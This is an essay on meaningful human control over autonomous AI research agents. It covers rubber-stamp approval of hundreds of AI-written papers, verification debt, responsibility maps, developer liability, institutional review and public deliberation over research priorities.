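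Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Suppose a self-driving laboratory shuts off a heater whenever a cleaner enters the room, because its designers considered cleaners' safety. The laboratory then tracks a good moral reason even while the scientists are asleep. If it instead sent the scientists requests for approval, and they approved every one without reading it, the laboratory would track that reason less well, even though more people were involved.

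*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which depends on how closely a system's behaviour varies with the reasons of the people in control. Tracking also requires a choice about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. A drug company and its patients could easily disagree in this way.

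### Three hundred results a week

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied the output of FARS, an AI research agent that started work on 12 February 2026. It produced more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. At that rate, four or five such systems would produce about 300 papers a week.

Suppose one scientist has to approve all 300 in a 40-hour week, which gives her eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes two hours, she can check 20, and she approves the other 280 after a glance. If 15 of the 300 are wrong and she picks her 20 at random, she will on average find one error and approve the other 14.

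Another laboratory then loses a year of work because of one of those 14. The record shows that she approved it, but not that her head of department set the target of 300 or that the developer knew the system sometimes misreads tables. If the investigation stops with her, she is in the moral crumple zone. She deserves some blame because she could have refused to sign papers she hadn't read, but the people who made careful reading impossible deserve at least as much.

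Her approval does little for tracking. She worries far more about errors in drug doses than about errors in the colour of a plastic, but if all 300 papers arrive in one queue with the same deadline, her concern makes no difference to what happens. It would make a difference if the system held back every paper on doses until a second experiment had confirmed the result.

Possibly nobody has the understanding that tracing requires, even though her name on every paper makes tracing look easier. She does not know how the system reached most of its results. The developer understands the system better but does not know that this laboratory uses it for drug doses.

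Pal and Mueller built software to help people in her position. It maps a large collection of AI-written papers, shows which weaknesses recur and picks out papers that deserve a closer look. They tried it on the first 103 FARS papers. An automated reviewer had given about three-quarters of them middling scores of between 5 and 6, so a scientist could not have used the scores alone to decide where to start.

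If this kind of sorting put eight of the 15 wrong papers among the 20 she checks, she would catch eight errors instead of one, but still miss seven. Pal and Mueller also warn that automated reviewers may repeat the mistakes of the systems they review. She should therefore choose a few of her 20 at random to find out what the sorting misses.

Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checks that scientists have put off on results they already rely on. They want researchers to stop at four points: when they select a hypothesis, test a method, turn a result into a claim, and put that claim into a paper. At each point, someone would record a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer. Each week, the scientist could then approve the 20 papers she had checked, if they were sound, and defer the other 280. After 50 weeks she would have 14,000 deferred papers, and her department could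 no longer claim that she was overseeing them. It would have to hire more people, slow the machines down or discard most of the papers.

### Dividing the responsibility

The scientist cannot solve this problem alone, because other people control how much work she gets and what the system does. King wants every institution to draw up a responsibility map before it switches on an autonomous system. The map would list who may authorise, monitor and suspend each kind of experiment, who may verify its conclusions, who may investigate and report failures, and who is legally accountable. He thinks responsibility should depend on control, knowledge of the risk, the ability to prevent harm and formal duties.

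Such a map would put the head of department's name next to the target of 300. Making it would require little more than some meetings, though managers may be reluctant to give up the freedom to be vague. The map could also create a moral crumple zone in writing if it lists one junior scientist as the person who verifies everything. King says that an overseer needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. The map should therefore state how many hours each person has for the job.

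Liability would reach developers, whom a university's map can't bind. A developer may know of a flaw that no user could see, and if it had to pay for the damage, it would have a strong reason to look for flaws and disclose them. But a false scientific result often causes no harm that a court will compensate. The revised EU directive on defective products covers injured patients, but not a laboratory that has wasted a year. The laboratory would have to rely on its contract, which the developer probably wrote. Stricter liability would also raise prices, and might lead developers to stop releasing free models whose uses they cannot control.

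Institutional review could prevent some of these losses. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues for AI scientists, but within institutions redesigned around verification, accountability, interpretability and safety. King would require a documented case that a system is safe, an independent evaluation and strict limits on what it may do. An institution would give the system more autonomy only after it had proved reliable with less. A review board could limit the 300 papers to the number the staff can check, which the scientist has no power to do.

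*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, cites earlier research that found institutions insufficiently prepared to oversee AI. Universities would have to pay for reviewers' expertise, and reviews would delay useful projects. A board that tried to approve individual results would soon face the same problem as the scientist. It should review systems instead and spend its remaining time on random checks.

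None of these arrangements settles what the 300 papers should be about. The philosopher Philip Kitcher addressed that question in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), on which Heidari and Mohseni draw. He argued that a research question's significance depends on what people care about, not on the facts alone. In his ideal, representatives of the public learn what different lines of research could achieve and what other people need. They revise their preferences accordingly and then agree on priorities, with experts advising on what is feasible. He did not want a simple vote, which he thought could neglect research whose value is hard to see.

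Public deliberation of this kind could move money towards a disease that mostly affects poor people, which none of the other proposals would do. But it would not catch wrong results, it is slow and expensive, and well-organised groups could dominate it. The case for public control is strongest where research endangers the public, as some biology does, but most research does not. Heidari and Mohseni would reserve full deliberation for sufficiently important decisions, as legislatures do, and let people delegate many routine ones.

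King suggests combining public aims with machine judgement through AI "virtual research councils", which would distribute money, computing and laboratory time within objectives that people have authorised. A citizens' panel might decide, for example, that a fifth of a medical fund should go to neglected diseases, and an AI system would choose the projects. This would keep the panel's work manageable, but the panel would need to see some of the rejected projects to know whether the system was applying the panel's priorities as intended.
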